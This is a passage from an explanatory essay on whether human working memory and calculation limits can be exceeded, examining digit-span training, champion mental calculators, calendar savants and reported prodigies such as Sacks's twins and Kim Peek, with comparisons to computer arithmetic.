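| 5810 | none, so he repeats it silently | end of the list |

To recall the list, he goes to each place in turn, finds the code there and turns it back into digits.

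The researchers tested this explanation by choosing which digits to give him. Before he had thought of using ages, they gave him lists that contained no possible running times, and his span fell by about 20%. When every group of digits could be a running time, his span rose by more than 25%.

These codes are chunks like those in Miller's account, but they don't fully explain 79 digits. A person with room for seven chunks of four digits each could repeat only 28. Another volunteer turned digits into dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3:42 p.m. on 3 September 1965, but she had no plan for where to put each group. She got stuck at about 18 digits, or four groups, and gave up after about 100 hours.

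SF also had trouble with more than about four groups, because he lost track of their order. He therefore combined the groups into larger ones, and later combined those as well. If each group has at most four parts, a group of groups can contain 16 digits, the next level 64, and the one above that 256. Someone who can handle only four things at a time can therefore reach 79 digits by adding levels.

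The way he recalled the digits fits this description. He said each group quickly, paused for about two seconds before the next, and lowered his voice at the end of a larger group. When the researchers showed him one group and asked for its neighbour, he took 4.4 seconds on average if the two groups belonged to the same larger group and about 10 seconds if they did not.

### What had not grown

Chase and Ericsson conclude in *Skill and Working Memory* (1982) that SF's short-term capacity stayed at three or four units throughout. He almost never made a group of more than four digits or combined more than four groups. When the researchers switched him to consonants after three months, he could repeat only about six. An increase in capacity should have helped him with letters too, even though he had hardly practised with them.

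The researchers also asked the student to recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a list and repeating it. He forgot only the last few digits, which he had been rehearsing, so the rest must already have been in long-term memory. After an hour's session he could still recall most of the digits he had heard that day, whereas beginners remember almost none.

The method takes time, so when the experimenter read three digits a second instead of one, SF's span dropped to eight or nine. After 250 hours of practice he could code a group or two even at that speed, but his span was still only about 11 digits.

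SF doesn't seem to have had a special gift for this. Chase and Ericsson taught his system to another runner, who reached 68 digits. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two people with average spans learned to recall 80 to 90 digits by turning them into historical dates or objects and using the method of loci. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* credits the competitor Lance Tschirhart with 456 digits in 2015, also at one per second.

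### Long-term memory used as working memory

Chase and Ericsson call this ability *skilled memory*. It combines links between new material and things the person already knows, a *retrieval structure* (a prepared set of places, such as SF's hierarchy), and enough practice to use both quickly.

In 1995, Ericsson and the psychologist Walter Kintsch extended the idea to other kinds of expertise under the name *long-term working memory*. On their account, as the psychologist Neil Charness describes it, an expert keeps a few cues in short-term memory, and each cue gives access to a large body of knowledge in long-term memory. The theory also covers ordinary skilled reading. Someone halfway through a novel can understand "she gave it back to him" without rehearsing the earlier chapters, because the sentence cues the reader's memory of the right people and object.

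If this is correct, the limit of four chunks matters less than it seems in any activity a person has practised for years. Ericsson and Charness (1994) write in *Expert Performance* that experts can acquire skills that "circumvent basic limits on working memory capacity". This counts against step 3 of the argument, at least for familiar work, where the limit would no longer restrict performance much. Such skills, like chunks in general, help less with new problems.

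SF was also slow to retrieve the groups he had memorized. In tests with lists of 30 digits, he needed 6.4 seconds on average to find a group from its place in the list, and he usually spent between 30 seconds and two minutes going over a long list before repeating it. He had to retrieve the groups a few at a time, and retrieving twenty groups that way doesn't require seeing how five of them interact, as Halford's hardest problems did. The experiments tested his recall and did not measure whether he reasoned any better.

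In a larger study of memory training, published in 2017, Martin Dresler and his colleagues compared 23 leading competitors in memory contests with people of similar age and intelligence, and found no clear differences in brain structure. The groups did differ in how activity in various brain regions rose and fell together. The team then had people with no experience of memory techniques practise the method of loci for half an hour a day over six weeks. Before the training, they recalled about 26 words from a list of 72, and afterwards they recalled about 62. Their patterns of brain activity had also become more like those of the competitors.

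One comparison group trained on the dual n-back task instead and gained only about 11 words. Learning a good method evidently improves recall of word lists far more than exercising working memory does. But those who learned the method improved on the kind of material it suits, which does not suggest that they became more intelligent.

### The scan of a champion calculator

Calculators have to remember the results of earlier steps while they work on later ones, so skilled memory should help them too. Chase and Ericsson note that experts in mental arithmetic generally have digit spans two or three times the normal size, as a side effect of their skill.

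The German calculator Rüdiger Gamm took up mental arithmetic at about 20 and practised for hours a day. In 2001, Mauro Pesenti and his colleagues used positron emission tomography, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to compare him with six people without his skill. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* (Minati and Sigala, 2013) explains that only Gamm showed extra activity during calculation in right prefrontal and medial temporal areas, which are associated with memory for events. Pesenti's team took this to mean that he stored intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieved them when needed, as the theory of long-term working memory predicts.

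The brain evidence comes from one man, Gamm, and the areas involved have other functions besides memory. A later scan of him with a different method mainly showed activity in frontal and parietal areas. The scans are compatible with skilled memory, but the behavioural experiments are stronger evidence for it.

In the best of these experiments, James Staszewski trained two undergraduates in mental multiplication for at least 175 hours over three years. They became much faster, partly from remembering intermediate results better and partly from finding better methods. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski (1998) add in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* that new methods often save time by replacing several steps with one remembered fact. For example, a person who remembers that 13 × 17 is 221 doesn't have to calculate it.

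### The Mental Calculation World Cup

Aaryan Shukla of India won the Mental Calculation World Cup in Paderborn, Germany, in 2022, at age 12, and again in 2024, at 14. The organisers' results on *Mental Calculation World Cup* show him first of 35 in 2024, with 819.84 points to 532.86 for Kaloyan Geshev of Bulgaria, who was also 14. Shukla has trained since he was six and practises for two to three hours a day, according to Khaleej Times' profile of him, *Dubai* (2025).

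The 2024 contest had four events that competitors could prepare for, including naming the weekday of dates, and five surprise tasks revealed on the day. Shukla beat Geshev by about 250 points in the four familiar events and by only 37 in the five surprises, meaning most of his lead was in tasks he had practised. He was still the best at the surprises, so his skill carries over to new arithmetic.

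One surprise task was much harder for everyone. World Mental Calculation's *Mental Calculation World Cup 2024* (2024) describes it as subtracting one product of two five-digit numbers from another, as in (13579 × 86420) − (31415 × 27182). Only two competitors solved two of these problems in the ten minutes allowed, yet Shukla can do ten separate five-digit multiplications in under a minute. A highly practised method no longer worked when two familiar calculations were combined, because the competitors had to invent a new method or hold a whole product in their heads.

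The best performance so far is also weak evidence of the brain's limits. In 2011, the record for dividing ten 10-digit numbers by 5-digit numbers was 6 minutes 7 seconds. By April 2026, Shukla had brought it down to 28.8 seconds. Human brains did not change in those fifteen years, so the improvement must have come from practice, better methods and more people trying. Humans may still be able to close some of the gap between today's best performance and the best possible one.

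### Multiplying two 20-digit numbers

At the 2022 event, outside the main competition, Shukla multiplied two 20-digit numbers in 1 minute 45 seconds, according to World Mental Calculation. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes 20 × 20 = 400 single-digit products. That works out at

400 products / 105 s ≈ 3.8 products per second

He also had to add the products, so the true number of steps is about twice as high if he worked digit by digit.

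This multiplication may require rather little memory. Under *Rules for Record Attempts for Mental Calculation*, the calculator can see the problem throughout and write the digits of the answer in any order, so he has to remember only intermediate results. His attempt probably followed similar rules, but the list of records has no modern category for 20-digit numbers, so his time is not confirmed there as his times for shorter multiplications are.

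Most competitors use a form of *criss-cross* multiplication, which produces the answer one digit at a time. For 23 × 41, it goes like this:

1. Multiply the units: 3 × 1 = 3. Write 3.
2. Multiply crosswise and add: 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14. Write 4 to the left of the 3 and carry 1.
3. Multiply the tens and add the carried 1: 2 × 4 + 1 = 9. Write 9, which gives 943.

When two 20-digit numbers are multiplied, the longest step adds up 20 products. Each product is at most 81, so even with the number carried over, the total never has more than four digits. The calculator has to remember that total and the current position, which fits easily into ordinary working memory, but must work through 400 products with extraordinary speed and accuracy.

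Shukla's speed is similar for shorter numbers. The next table uses times from Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 5-digit numbers (set of 10)* and its page for 8-digit numbers, and includes Zacharias Dase, a nineteenth-century German calculator:

| Calculation | Time | Single-digit products | Products per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla, ten pairs of 5-digit numbers | 51.69 s | 250 | 4.8 |
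| Shukla, ten pairs of 8-digit numbers | 155.41 s | 640 | 4.1 |
| Shukla, one pair of 20-digit numbers | 105 s | 400 | 3.8 |
| Dase, one pair of 20-digit numbers | 360 s | 400 | 1.1 |

(The list of records gives 145.4 seconds for the 8-digit numbers on the same day, which would make the rate 4.4 products per second.) These rates are in units of the school method, so they may overstate the number of mental steps. Someone who had memorized every product of two-digit numbers could treat each 20-digit number as ten pairs of digits and would need only 100 products. Shukla can't tell us how many steps he takes, since he told Guinness World Records that he cannot explain what happens in his head.

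In another of his records the numbers do not stay in view. Alabama Public Radio (2025) describes how 100 random four-digit numbers flashed up one at a time, and Shukla gave their sum 30.9 seconds after the first appeared. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, so each carries about 13 bits, and he took them in at

100 × log₂ 9,000 / 30.9 s ≈ 42.5 bits/s

That is about four times Zheng and Meister's round figure, although close to their estimates for reading and speech. He had to remember only the running total, and the final sum carries fewer than 20 bits. But misreading a single digit would normally have made the sum wrong.

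### Ten billion times faster

One core of an ordinary laptop processor runs about three billion cycles a second and can start multiplying two 19-digit numbers in each cycle. Numbers of 20 digits are slightly too long for this, so a program splits each into two parts, multiplies the parts and adds the results. Allowing a generous thirty cycles, this takes ten billionths of a second. Shukla took 105 seconds, about ten billion times as long.

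Slow neurons account for only part of this difference. If the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, the processor's cycles are some 30 million times faster, which leaves a factor of about 300 to explain. Much of the rest comes from the circuit's design, which computes hundreds of small products at once, while a human calculator works through them more or less in sequence. The brain also processes information in parallel, but this helps little with multiplication.

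So arithmetic ability can go far beyond that of the best human, which is solid support for the last step of the argument in this one domain. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, could do about 350 multiplications of 10-digit numbers a second. That is equivalent to 35,000 single-digit products a second, nearly ten thousand times Shukla's rate. Yet for decades afterwards, computers could not reliably read handwritten digits, which most children learn to do at school. Since a machine can be thousands of times better than people at one mental task and worse at another, we can't use the gap in arithmetic to estimate the gap elsewhere.

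Arithmetic itself has a part that speed did not solve. For thousands of years, everyone multiplied long numbers with about *n*² products for *n* digits, and in the 1950s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better. In 1960 a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, heard him say so at a seminar and found a better method within a week. For 23 × 41, it needs three products instead of four:

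- 2 × 4 = 8
- 3 × 1 = 3
- (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25

Subtracting the first two from the third leaves 14, the same middle number that the criss-cross method reached with two products. The answer is again 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. Applying the trick twice to 20-digit numbers cuts the 400 products to about 225 but requires more additions, and the reduction is greater for longer numbers. CNRS News describes an even faster method by David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven, which takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps. For numbers with a million digits, this means roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring how long each step takes.

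A computer running the school method ten billion times faster than Shukla would never have found Karatsuba's trick, because the method doesn't include a search for shortcuts. Speed can help a program find shortcuts if it has some way to search for them. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind reported that their program AlphaTensor had discovered ways to multiply certain tables of numbers with fewer multiplications than the best previously known methods. That problem had a precise goal and an automatic test of whether each attempt worked, which many other problems lack.

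## Savants who name the weekday of any date

Champion calculators practise for years with methods they have learned or worked out. Savants seem harder to explain, because many have an intellectual disability and nobody taught them their skill. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018) define *savant syndrome* as remarkable talent in one or more areas in a person who also has a developmental condition, usually autism. They call a savant *prodigious* if the skill would be exceptional in anyone. The typical talents are drawing, music, mental arithmetic, memory for facts and *calendar calculation*, the ability to name the weekday of any date.

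Estimates of the proportion of autistic people who are savants range from 1 in 200 to more than 1 in 3, and about 1 in 10 is also a common figure. Bouvet, Donnadieu and colleagues (2014), in *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*, consider 1 in 200 far too low and prefer about 1 in 3. Hughes and his colleagues give a figure of up to 37%, but this is not independent support, because both teams cite the same 2009 study, which relied partly on parents' reports.

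Much of the disagreement is about what to count. A boy who barely speaks but plays the piano as well as other children his age has a skill far above his general level, but he is not a prodigy. The definition of autism matters too. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* (Mottron, Ostrolenk and Gagnon, 2021) puts the prevalence of autism at about 1 in 200 people for its classic form and 1 in 50 for the whole spectrum.

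### Working out 31 July 1914

Calendar calculation looks like one of the most impressive savant skills, but it is fairly easy to learn. For 31 July 1914, a common method adds these numbers:

- the day of the month, 31
- a code for July, 6
- the last two digits of the year, 14
- the number of leap years since 1900, 3
- a code for the century, 0

The total is 54. Dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, and if Sunday is 0, then 5 is Friday.

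The method works because weekdays repeat every seven days, so only remainders after dividing by seven matter. In an ordinary year, 181 days come before July, which is 25 weeks and 6 days, so the code for July is 6. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day, so each new year moves a date forward by one weekday, and each leap day moves it forward by one more. From 1900 to July 1914, a date moves forward 14 weekdays for the years and 3 for the leap days of 1904, 1908 and 1912.

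The codes for the twelve months, starting with January, are 0, 3, 3, 6, 1, 4, 6, 2, 5, 0, 3 and 5. The century code is 0 for the 1900s and 6 for the 2000s. In January and February of a leap year, the calculator subtracts 1, because the leap day has not happened yet.

This takes very little working memory, because a person can discard sevens along the way. The 31 becomes 3, and adding 6 gives 9, which becomes 2. The 14 can be ignored because it is a multiple of seven, and adding 3 gives 5. Apart from the date itself, the person has to remember only a running total that never exceeds 12.

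### Why distant years are not much harder

A year can start on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year, so there are only 14 different calendars. Their order normally repeats every 28 years. In that time, a date moves forward 28 weekdays for the years and 7 for the leap days, which makes 35, or five full weeks. The calendar for 1914 therefore came back in 1942, 1970, 1998 and 2026.

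The 28-year cycle breaks at most century years, because 1900 and 2100, for example, are not leap years, although 2000 was. The full pattern takes 400 years, which contain 97 leap years. The shift is then

400 + 97 = 497 = 71 × 7

so the whole calendar repeats exactly. A person who knows this can treat the year 820,000 as the year 2000, because the difference is a multiple of 400. Some savants can answer questions across 40,000 years, according to Reidy (2012), in *Savant Calendrical Knowledge*. That range sounds superhuman, but it is the same 400 years a hundred times over.

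### Three explanations and their predictions

Savants might remember the weekdays of individual dates, calculate them with a method like the one above, or rely on regularities they have picked up without being able to state them. English speakers rely on a regularity of this kind when they say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", although few could give the rule.

The explanations make different predictions, including about *reversed* questions, which give the weekday and ask for the date, such as "In which years does 1 March fall on a Friday?"

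| | Rote memory | Calculation | Unstated regularities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response times | Similar for all well-studied dates | Longer for dates that need more steps | Shorter after a date with a related pattern |
| Errors | Scattered gaps | Repeated, if a rule is wrong | Mostly where a pattern breaks, as in 2100 |
| Distant dates | Impossible beyond the calendars studied | Correct but slower | Possible as far as the pattern is familiar |
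| Reversed questions | Possible if recall works both ways | Slow, because the person must try many dates | Quick |

Savants may also combine them. Someone could remember the calendars of recent years, for example, and use the 28-year cycle to reach the rest.

### Response times, errors and brain scans

A range of 40,000 years rules out pure rote memory, since no printed calendar goes that far. Response times also suggest that savants use patterns. In any ordinary year, 1 March and 1 November fall on the same weekday. Hughes and his colleagues describe evidence that savants name the weekday of 1 November faster right after being asked about 1 March than after being asked about 1 September, which falls on a different weekday. But people who were taught the rule show the same effect, so the effect doesn't show whether savants could state the rule.

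Savants also tend to take longer over more remote years, either because those years need more calculation or because they have practised them less. In 2009, Richard Cowan and the neuroscientist Chris Frith scanned two savants to find out which. Minati and Sigala describe how areas in the savants' parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, were more active for more remote dates. These areas are also active in mental arithmetic, so Cowan and Frith concluded that savants calculate the weekday and are good at it because they practise intensively.

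The result is suggestive, but it comes from two people, and head movements spoiled one savant's arithmetic scans. Less familiar questions might also increase activity in these areas just because they take more effort. An earlier scan of another savant found activity in frontal and temporal areas, which is more consistent with memory.

The ability of Minati and Sigala's own participant, YV, is easier to interpret because he can explain his method. He is not autistic, has a postgraduate education in mathematics and computer science, and can name up to 93 weekdays in a minute. Each answer is one of only seven weekdays, so his top speed is about 4 bits per second, well within the normal range for human throughput. His method takes an average of four additions and three divisions per date.

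In the scanner, YV saw statements such as "07-Feb-1972 is a Monday" and had to say whether each was true. Guessing would have been right half the time.

| Dates | Questions answered in the same total time | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Close (1970–1989 and 2010–2029) | 103 | 97% |
| Intermediate (1900–1910 and 2100–2110) | 76 | 82% |
| Remote (1753–1800 and 2200–2269) | 70 | 77% |

YV said he used shortcuts and remembered facts for close dates. For remote dates, he first converted the year to a more familiar one, such as 2238 to 1838. His brain activity differed little between close and remote dates, although the connections between regions seemed to change. His slower answers for remote dates and his own description are clearer evidence that one person can combine memory with calculation.

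YV's case also makes errors harder to interpret, because it shows that a savant who certainly calculates can still get nearly a quarter of remote dates wrong. Even a person with the right rules can slip. Laurent Mottron's team tested DBC, an autistic savant of normal intelligence, on every date in a year and repeated the test a year later. His errors were randomly distributed and changed from one year to the next, according to the abstract, reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club. The team took this as evidence that he did not use an algorithm, because a wrong rule should produce the same errors each time.

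### A mathematician against six savants

Comparing savants with other people who calculate weekdays is a more direct test of whether savants can do something special. Budge's *It will happen on the 32nd of the month* describes a study by Richard Cowan and Neil O'Connor that included JC, a Princeton mathematics professor who had devised his own method as a teenager. JC was faster than five of the six savants on twentieth-century dates. He beat all six on dates from 2079 to 2099, and matched the best of them on dates up to the year 820,000.

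JC struggled, though, with reversed questions, which ask for the years when a date falls on a given weekday, while the more able savants could list many such years in order. Mottron and his colleagues write that a savant can list the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can give the weekday of 31 July 1914. This looks like good evidence that savants don't calculate by the usual method, which would require testing one year after another.

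But the answers to reversed questions also follow a pattern. 1 March fell on a Friday in 2002, 2013, 2019 and 2024, and will again in 2030. The gaps are 11, 6, 5 and 6 years, and this 28-year sequence then repeats. Someone who knows the gaps can count forward. JC could surely have memorized four numbers, so his difficulty probably reflects what he had practised rather than a limit on his ability.

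*Calendar calculating savants with autism* (Jarrett, 2009) describes another study, in which Anna Dubischar-Krivec and her colleagues compared three autistic savants with three non-autistic calendar calculators. The savants did better than the other calculators on past dates but not on future ones. This suggests that memory plays a larger part in the savants' skill, since people have more chances to see past dates on calendars. The savants had no general advantage in memory, and the other calculators did better on a measure of working memory. Heavey (1997) also found that the superior memory of ten savants was specific to their talent. Skilled memory is similarly specific, as with SF, who could repeat 79 digits but only about six consonants.

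### A man who thinks of weekdays as musical notes

Savants can rarely explain how they get their answers. One exception is FC, an autistic Frenchman in his twenties whom Bouvet and her colleagues studied. He named the correct weekday for nine of ten past dates and nine of ten future ones, all between 1993 and 2031. Guessing would get one or two in ten right, so he clearly has the skill, but with only 20 questions, his score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

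He also answered reversed questions, such as in which months of 2007 the fifth fell on a Monday (February, March and November). Across ten such questions, he gave 16 of the 20 correct months, left out three and made one mistake.

FC said that he does this with musical notes. C is Monday, D is Tuesday, and so on up to B, which is Sunday. This could help because the white keys of a piano repeat every seven notes, just as weekdays repeat every seven days. To find the weekday five days after a Friday, he can start at G and count up five white keys to E, which is Wednesday, without dividing by seven. He must still know something about how dates and weekdays fit together to find the starting note.

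Bouvet and her colleagues attribute FC's skill to *veridical mapping*, the ability to notice that two systems share a structure and link their matching parts. They think this ability is stronger in autistic people and helps explain his absolute pitch. FC's account fits their theory well, but they didn't test whether he thinks of notes while answering questions about dates, or whether he would do worse without them.

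FC's working memory does not seem unusual, since his score for repeating digits was exactly average. His full IQ was 68, against an average of 100, but he scored at the 95th percentile on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about patterns. This makes his skill with dates much less surprising than it would be given his IQ alone. Psychologists often doubt that savants calculate because many of them are poor at arithmetic, but this objection has little force for FC, who can add and multiply numbers of up to four digits in his head.

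### Teaching the skill in 35 minutes

Hughes and his colleagues tried to teach calendar calculation to 58 people who didn't already have the skill: 13 autistic people with other savant skills, 10 autistic people without any, and 35 people who were neither autistic nor savants. Before the training, the participants added pairs of two-digit numbers, and the three groups did not differ clearly in speed or accuracy. But each group averaged more than 19 correct answers out of 20, so the test was too easy to detect differences among people who were good at arithmetic.

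The online training lasted about 35 minutes and covered only the year 2015. It taught three rules:

1. Some months match. For example, March and November start on the same weekday.
2. Some months follow on from others. If 1 March is a Sunday, then 1 June is a Monday and 1 September is a Tuesday.
3. The 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month all fall on the same weekday.

Participants then answered 40 questions. Half were easier because the previous question had the same answer under the first rule. The times below are for the harder half:

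| Group | Correct answers, all questions | Average time, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic savants | 74% | 17.8 seconds |
| Autistic people without savant skills | 58% | 12.1 seconds |
| Neither autistic nor savants | 77% | 12.1 seconds |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but savants were significantly slower than both other groups on the harder questions. Ordinary participants reached about 77% after little more than half an hour, while guessing would give 14%. Hughes and his colleagues had excluded some people who seemed disengaged, including six who scored below chance. These participants covered only a single year, which is much easier than covering a century, but they also had almost no practice.

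Hughes and his colleagues think the savants were slower because they checked their answers more carefully. But the extra time did not make them more accurate than the non-savants, so they may also have found the task harder. The result is evidence against the idea that savants learn any rule-based skill faster. It is weaker evidence about how calendar savants learn, because the tutorials gave everyone the rules, and a savant might still be unusually good at discovering such rules from old calendars.

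### What interest and practice leave unexplained

Savants may get far more practice than anyone notices. FC had been interested in calendars since he was six, but his parents did not know he could calculate weekdays until researchers tested him. A child who spent an hour a day on calendars from age six to eleven would practice for about 1,800 hours, nearly eight times as long as SF did. Budge writes that the skill often emerges suddenly between the ages of five and eight, but in some of these cases it may have developed gradually before adults noticed it.

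A beginner's skill also looks fairly ordinary. Richard Cowan followed two boys, aged five and six, who studied calendars. They could name weekdays for fewer than ten calendar years and took more than ten seconds to answer. They had noticed patterns in the calendar that let them work out weekdays in less familiar years. They were also exceptionally good at arithmetic for their age, so practice was not their only advantage.

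In another part of their study, Hughes and his colleagues gave questionnaires to 44 autistic savants, 36 other autistic people and 31 people who were neither autistic nor savants. Both autistic groups reported a more detail-focused style of thinking than the third group, but they did not differ clearly from each other. This style might therefore help explain why savant skills are more common in autistic people, but not why only some autistic people develop them.

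The savants reported more sensitivity to sights and sounds, a stronger drive to analyse systems, and more need to get things "just right". These traits could lead someone to spend thousands of hours on calendars. But the savants described both their traits and their skills themselves. One measure on which they scored higher also includes the statement "I am fascinated by numbers". Someone with a talent for mathematics would agree with that, so their agreement doesn't show whether the fascination came before the talent.

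Interest and practice could account for most of calendar calculation, including the range of years savants can cover and much of their speed. They don't explain as well how children discover the rules without help, or why only some people who love calendars become so good at it. Cowan suggested settling the question by giving a group of children calendars and minimal instruction, then following their development, but he did not expect parents to volunteer their children.

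Calendar savants are poor evidence that a human brain can exceed the usual limits on working memory. The task needs only a small running total, and a mathematician using his own method could match the best savants on most questions. Someone like FC is unusual because he taught himself so much about the calendar while finding ordinary conversation difficult. That suggests people can master one complicated system without being good at most others, but it doesn't show that they can think beyond the human range.

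## Savants said to see primes, count at a glance and recall whole books

The abilities of calendar savants fall well within ordinary limits, but observers have reported other savants whose abilities are much harder to explain. Identical twins seemed to recognize twenty-digit prime numbers, and an American man seemed to know thousands of books by heart. If these reports are accurate, a human brain can do things that the usual limits on calculation and throughput appear to rule out. It therefore matters who observed these feats, how they excluded other explanations, and whether anyone repeated the tests.

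### The twins and their primes

In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks reports meeting twins, whom he calls John and Michael, in a state hospital in 1966, when they were 26. One day he found them taking turns saying six-figure numbers and smiling at each one. He wrote the numbers down and checked them against a table at home. All of them were prime, meaning they can be divided evenly only by 1 and themselves.

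The next day Sacks brought a book of primes and joined in. He offered an eight-figure prime, and after half a minute or more both twins smiled. John thought for at least five minutes and produced a nine-figure number, and Michael produced another. Sacks answered with a ten-figure prime. John then produced a twelve-figure number, and an hour later the twins were exchanging twenty-figure numbers. Sacks's book stopped at ten figures, so he could only assume that the longer numbers were prime.

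The six-figure numbers are the best evidence in the story. Only about one six-figure number in 13 is prime, so even a handful of primes would be unlikely to come up by chance. But Sacks doesn't say how many he wrote down, and he seems never to have offered the twins a number that looked prime but wasn't. Johnson (2013), in *Oliver Sacks and the Amazing Twins*, asks whether they would have smiled at such a number too. They may have been pleased just that someone had joined their game. Johnson adds that Sacks wrote about the twins almost 20 years later, when they lived apart and had lost their skill with numbers.

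Yamaguchi (2006) also questioned the book of primes, because there are about 455 million primes with ten figures or fewer, far too many for one volume. A list that the mathematician Derrick Norman Lehmer published in 1914 has 5,000 numbers on each large page and stops just past ten million. At that density, a complete list of primes up to ten figures would take about 91,000 pages. When Yamaguchi asked about this, Sacks replied that he had lost the book and that it might have gone up to only eight figures. If so, he could not have used it to find his ten-figure prime or to check the twins' nine-figure numbers.

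Doubts about Sacks's accuracy have since grown. In December 2025, Rachel Aviv reported in The New Yorker on his private journals, in which he wrote of his guilt over "my lies, falsifications", according to Psychiatric Times' *In Memoriam, Epilogue* (2026). Horgan (2025), in *Oliver Sacks Fudged Facts. Does That Bother Me?*, notes that Aviv found fabrications in the book that contains the twins' story. Neither commentary mentions the twins, so they don't prove that he made the story up, but they are a reason to want independent evidence.

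Independent evidence about the twins' other abilities comes from psychiatrists who had already studied them under the names George and Charles. Horwitz, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1965), in *Identical Twin-"Idiot Savants"-Calendar Calculators*, put their IQs between 60 and 70 and wrote that they might give 8 as the product of 3 and 6. Horwitz, Deming and Winter (1969) followed up in *A Further Account of the Idiots Savants, Experts with the Calendar*. Neither paper mentions primes, although the researchers asked each twin roughly 300 questions about dates.

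Some details in the 1969 paper make Sacks's story less mysterious. George could add 39 and 27 by turning them into 40 and 26, although Sacks believed that the twins could "calculate nothing". When the twins were together, Charles usually copied George's answer within a fraction of a second, so their matching answers were not independent. For weeks, the twins denied having seen a table of Easter dates or evaded the question, then agreed that there was one at home. They could also have seen a table of primes without anyone at the hospital knowing.

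### Testing whether a number is prime

The simplest test is to try dividing the number by smaller primes. It is enough to go up to the square root, because if a number has two factors, they can't both be larger than that. Yamaguchi (2009), in *Savant syndrome and prime numbers*, gives the number of divisions for some examples. The table extends his count to the longest numbers in the story:

| Number | Divisions to confirm that it is prime | Time at one division per second |
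|---|---|---|
| 100,003 | 65 | about a minute |
| Just under 1 million | 168 | about 3 minutes |
| About 63 million | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| Twelve figures | up to 78,000 | up to 22 hours |
| Twenty figures | up to 455 million | up to 14 years |

Michael took five minutes over a twelve-figure number, so he can't have been using this method at anything like a human speed.

A faster test uses a theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated in the seventeenth century. If *p* is an odd prime, then 2^(*p* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 11, 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is 93 × 11 + 1. For 9, 2⁸ is 256, which is 28 × 9 + 4, so 9 is not prime. Rarely, a composite number also passes. Squaring repeatedly and taking the remainder each time keeps the numbers manageable, but testing a twelve-figure number still takes about 40 squarings of numbers with up to twelve figures. Yamaguchi observes that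 if the twins had understood this method, the diagnosis of impairment would have been wrong.

Yamaguchi is inclined to believe that the twins produced six-figure primes, but he doubts the rest. He suggests that they tried only the first several dozen primes as divisors, which would occasionally let a composite number through. Errors would be more frequent than that, because only about three in four of the six-figure numbers not divisible by any of the first 50 primes are prime. If Sacks wrote down ten numbers, two or three of them should have been composite.

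Memory more easily explains a list of primes with no errors. The twins needed only a few dozen six-digit primes to play the game Sacks overheard, and they had excellent memories for dates. Memory would not explain an ability to recognize primes of twelve or twenty digits, but nobody knows whether they had it.

Better-supported reports involve much smaller numbers. A correspondent told Sacks about Joe, a young autistic man who said that 7241 was divisible by 13 and 557 and that 8741 was prime. He was right about both, and confirming that 8741 is prime takes only 24 divisions. Yamaguchi mentions another savant whom psychologists tested with numbers up to 993. Each of those takes at most 11 divisions to check.

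### The box of matches

Sacks also describes a box of matches that fell from the twins' table. Both cried "111", then murmured "37" three times. Sacks counted the matches and found 111, which is 3 × 37. The twins told him they had seen the number rather than counted.

Seeing 111 objects without counting would be far beyond the ordinary limit of about four. But Sacks saw this apparent feat once, by accident, and the matches belonged to the twins, who could have counted them beforehand. Someone fascinated by numbers might also know that 111 is three times 37. A simple test would have been to drop boxes filled by someone else and ask each twin separately how many matches had fallen.

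### Kim Peek's thousands of books

Kim Peek, who inspired the main character in the film *Rain Man*, is the usual example of a savant with a seemingly limitless memory. Reports differ on how many books he knew. Treffert and Wallace (2002) write in *Islands of Genius* that he knew more than 7,600 by heart. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian gives 9,000, and Popular Science's *The Master Memories of Savants* gives more than 12,000. He may have read more books between these reports, but it is unclear who counted them or how much of a book he had to remember for it to be included.

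Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Mail & Guardian reports that Peek read Tom Clancy's *The Hunt for Red October* in just over an hour. Four months later, when someone asked him to name the Russian radio operator, he quoted the whole passage. Charuchandra's *Savant in the Limelight, 1988–2009* recounts a phone call in the 1980s between Peek and Darold Treffert, an expert on savants. Peek asked for Treffert's date of birth and listed historical events from that day and week, which convinced Treffert that Peek was a savant.

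Both stories suggest an exceptional memory, but a person can know many facts and some striking passages without knowing whole books by heart. Researchers could have tested Peek by opening a hundred of his books at random pages, reading out a line from each and asking him for the next one. There seems to be no published test like this, and Peek died in 2009.

His speed would be even more remarkable than the number of books. Scientific American's *A window on savant syndrome closes with the death of Kim Peek* reports that he could read a page in 10 seconds or less and recite passages word for word after one reading. If a page has 300 words, the calculation that Zheng and Meister used for typing gives

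300 words × 5 characters × 1 bit / 10 s = 150 bits/s

That is more than three times their highest figure for reading. If Peek kept only the main facts from each page, his rate could have been ordinary, so how exceptional he was depends on how much he could repeat.

The brain would have less trouble storing the text. By the same calculation, 9,000 books of 100,000 words contain about half a gigabyte, and psychologists know of no firm limit on long-term memory. Even perfect recall of all 9,000 books would not show that Peek could hold more than a few chunks in mind while thinking.

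### Daniel Tammet divides 13 by 97

Daniel Tammet, a British savant with a mild form of autism, recited 22,514 digits of pi in 2004. Unlike Peek's recall of books, this is easy to check, since every digit is either right or wrong. But other people can do it too. Yamaguchi notes that Akira Haraguchi recited 83,431 digits in 2005 and 100,000 the following year.

Tammet says that numbers appear to him as shapes and that these help him calculate. His division of 13 by 97 seemed to support this, because he could recite a long string of decimals without any visible working. Fractions with 7 as the denominator show why the task is easier than it looks:

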